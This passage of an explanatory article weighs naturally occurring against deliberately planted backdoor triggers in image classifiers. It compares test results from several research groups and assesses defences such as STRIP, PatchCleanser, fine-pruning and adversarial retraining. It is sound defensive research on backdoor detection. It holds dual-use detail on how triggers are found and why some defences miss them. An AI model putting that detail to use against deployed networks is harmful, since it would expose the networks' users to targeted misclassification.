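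The scores can also reveal tampering after a backdoor has stopped working. In one model, an attempt to disguise the backdoor had destroyed it, but a token from the trigger still ranked first. An image classifier trained from scratch has no base model to subtract, so this exact comparison isn't available for most of the networks Tao and colleagues scanned.

A simpler test is to try the trigger on clean networks trained for the same task. Wang and Zhao made this comparison for attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. One of their own triggers worked on 99.97% of eligible images in a backdoored CIFAR-10 network and 4.89% in a clean one, so that backdoor clearly came from the tampering.

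The result was very different for an earlier attack called ADBA, whose trigger worked on 97.64% of images in the backdoored CIFAR-10 network and 94.41% in the clean one. Planting the trigger added only about three percentage points because the attackers had optimised a pattern that closely resembled a universal perturbation. Planting it also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 90.63% to 73.75%.

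On 50 classes from ImageNet, the same attack's trigger worked on 1.18% of images in the clean network and 90.09% in the backdoored one. This gap overstates the evidence for planting, because the trigger raised the probability of the target label by only about 18 percentage points in the backdoored network. That network was apparently giving the target label to most images even without the trigger, and it labelled only 27.34% of ordinary images correctly.

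Trying a trigger on other networks can therefore show that the supplier didn't cause its effect, but not that the supplier never planted it. Nor does a trigger's failure on other networks prove tampering, since Tao and colleagues' VGG triggers were natural and still worked poorly on other designs. The comparison should at least include clean networks with the same design as the suspect.

### Whether natural triggers are as dangerous

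Tao and colleagues say that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones. An attacker who has a public network and a few images can compute a natural trigger without tampering with the network's training. The trigger may also be smaller than a planted one, and therefore harder to notice. Since some triggers work on several networks, an attacker might not need the victim's exact network.

TrojAI's evaluators, by contrast, concluded that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". They experimented on networks from the eleventh round, which recognised traffic signs in 256×256-pixel scenes. They optimised patches of three sizes, either on the sign or in the top right corner of the scene. The planted polygons were about as large as the smallest patches on the sign and almost always worked. Once the evaluators had set aside patches that rediscovered a planted trigger,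 it seems that no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of patch size. The evaluators' largest corner patch was 48×48 pixels, about as many pixels as the planted ImageNet patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison, and it consistently had a high success rate. At 16×16 pixels, the typical success rate was below 20%. Tao and colleagues' size limit allows the larger patches, whereas the evaluators drew their conclusion from patches as small as the round's own polygons. The evaluators also thought their largest patches succeeded because the network treated them as the main sign in the scene, which makes them less convincing as hidden triggers.

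Tao and colleagues tested their patches on standard photographs, while the evaluators' patches had to work under the same simulated rain, fog and other effects as the training images. The sign networks had also been trained to resist adversarial examples, unlike most of the networks in the public scan. Given these differences, both results could be correct for the networks they cover.

An attacker who plants a trigger can choose its pattern freely, an advantage that success rates don't show. A yellow Post-it note worked in *BadNets* because the attackers had trained the network to respond to it. A natural trigger has to use the particular pattern the network already responds to. When the evaluators replaced their optimised patches with plain black ones, random noise or an unfamiliar sign, success rates were lower at every size. Black patches and noise in the corner of the scene had no effect.

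Anyone with the network can search for a natural trigger, whereas only the attacker and anyone who discovers the pattern can use a planted one. Someone with the network could also compute a separate adversarial example for each image, but a natural trigger is more dangerous because the same pattern can be reused without further computation.

Liu and colleagues think a trigger's origin should decide what happens to the network. They would reject a network with a planted trigger as malicious, but would let users who take precautions keep one with natural triggers, since its maker has done nothing wrong. This is sensible advice about whom to trust, but it gives less protection to someone who uses the network where an attacker could apply the junco patch, because the patch works whether or not anyone planted it.

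### What a defender can do

Defences designed for planted triggers mostly failed when Tao and colleagues tried them on natural ones. STRIP, for example, blends each incoming image with many clean images and flags it as carrying a trigger if the label rarely changes. Tao and colleagues set STRIP to reject 1% of clean images and tested it on 20 ImageNet networks. Against patches meant for every label, it let through fewer than 20% of the triggered images on only three networks. Against triggers that change features, it protected none. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers use the same features as ordinary images, so blending hides them, whereas a planted trigger remains distinctive.

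PatchCleanser covers parts of the image and certifies a label if it stays the same wherever the cover is placed. It certified close to 0% of the images with natural triggers. Many of these triggers spread over a large area, and a cover big enough to hide them also hides what the image shows.

Another defence, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then briefly retrains the network. It assumes that a planted backdoor uses neurons the network doesn't otherwise need. After pruning, a new search found patches that worked as well as before, and feature changes that worked only slightly less well than before. Natural triggers rely on neurons that the network also needs for ordinary images, so pruning leaves those neurons in place.

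Retraining the network against found triggers, called model hardening, worked better. The defender repeatedly searches for triggers during training and teaches the network to give the correct label despite them. Tao and colleagues tried this on one CIFAR-10 network, once with patches and once with feature changes. The table shows the success rates of triggers from a new search after each kind of retraining.

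| | Original network | Retrained against patches | Retrained against feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Fixed patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch that varies with the image | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Pixels whose shape and place vary | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite (half of another picture) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
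| Photo filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Artistic style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Each form of retraining helped most against the kind of trigger it had used, so a defender would probably need both. Retraining against patches raised the network's error rate on ordinary images from 6.93% to 8.96%, which is 29% more mistakes, though Tao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. The low success rates were measured with patches found by the same method as those used for retraining, so a different method might still find patches that the network never learned to resist.

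Liu and colleagues found natural triggers harder to remove than planted ones. They retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 networks against the triggers found in them, then measured how large a new trigger had to be to work. In the poisoned networks, the average size rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. In the clean networks, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. This would make sense if a planted trigger relies on an extra learned response that retraining can remove, while a natural one relies on features the network uses to recognise things.

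The composites are the clearest example, since neither kind of retraining reduced their success rate. A network that learned to ignore half of an aeroplane would also do worse on ordinary photographs in which something hides the other half.
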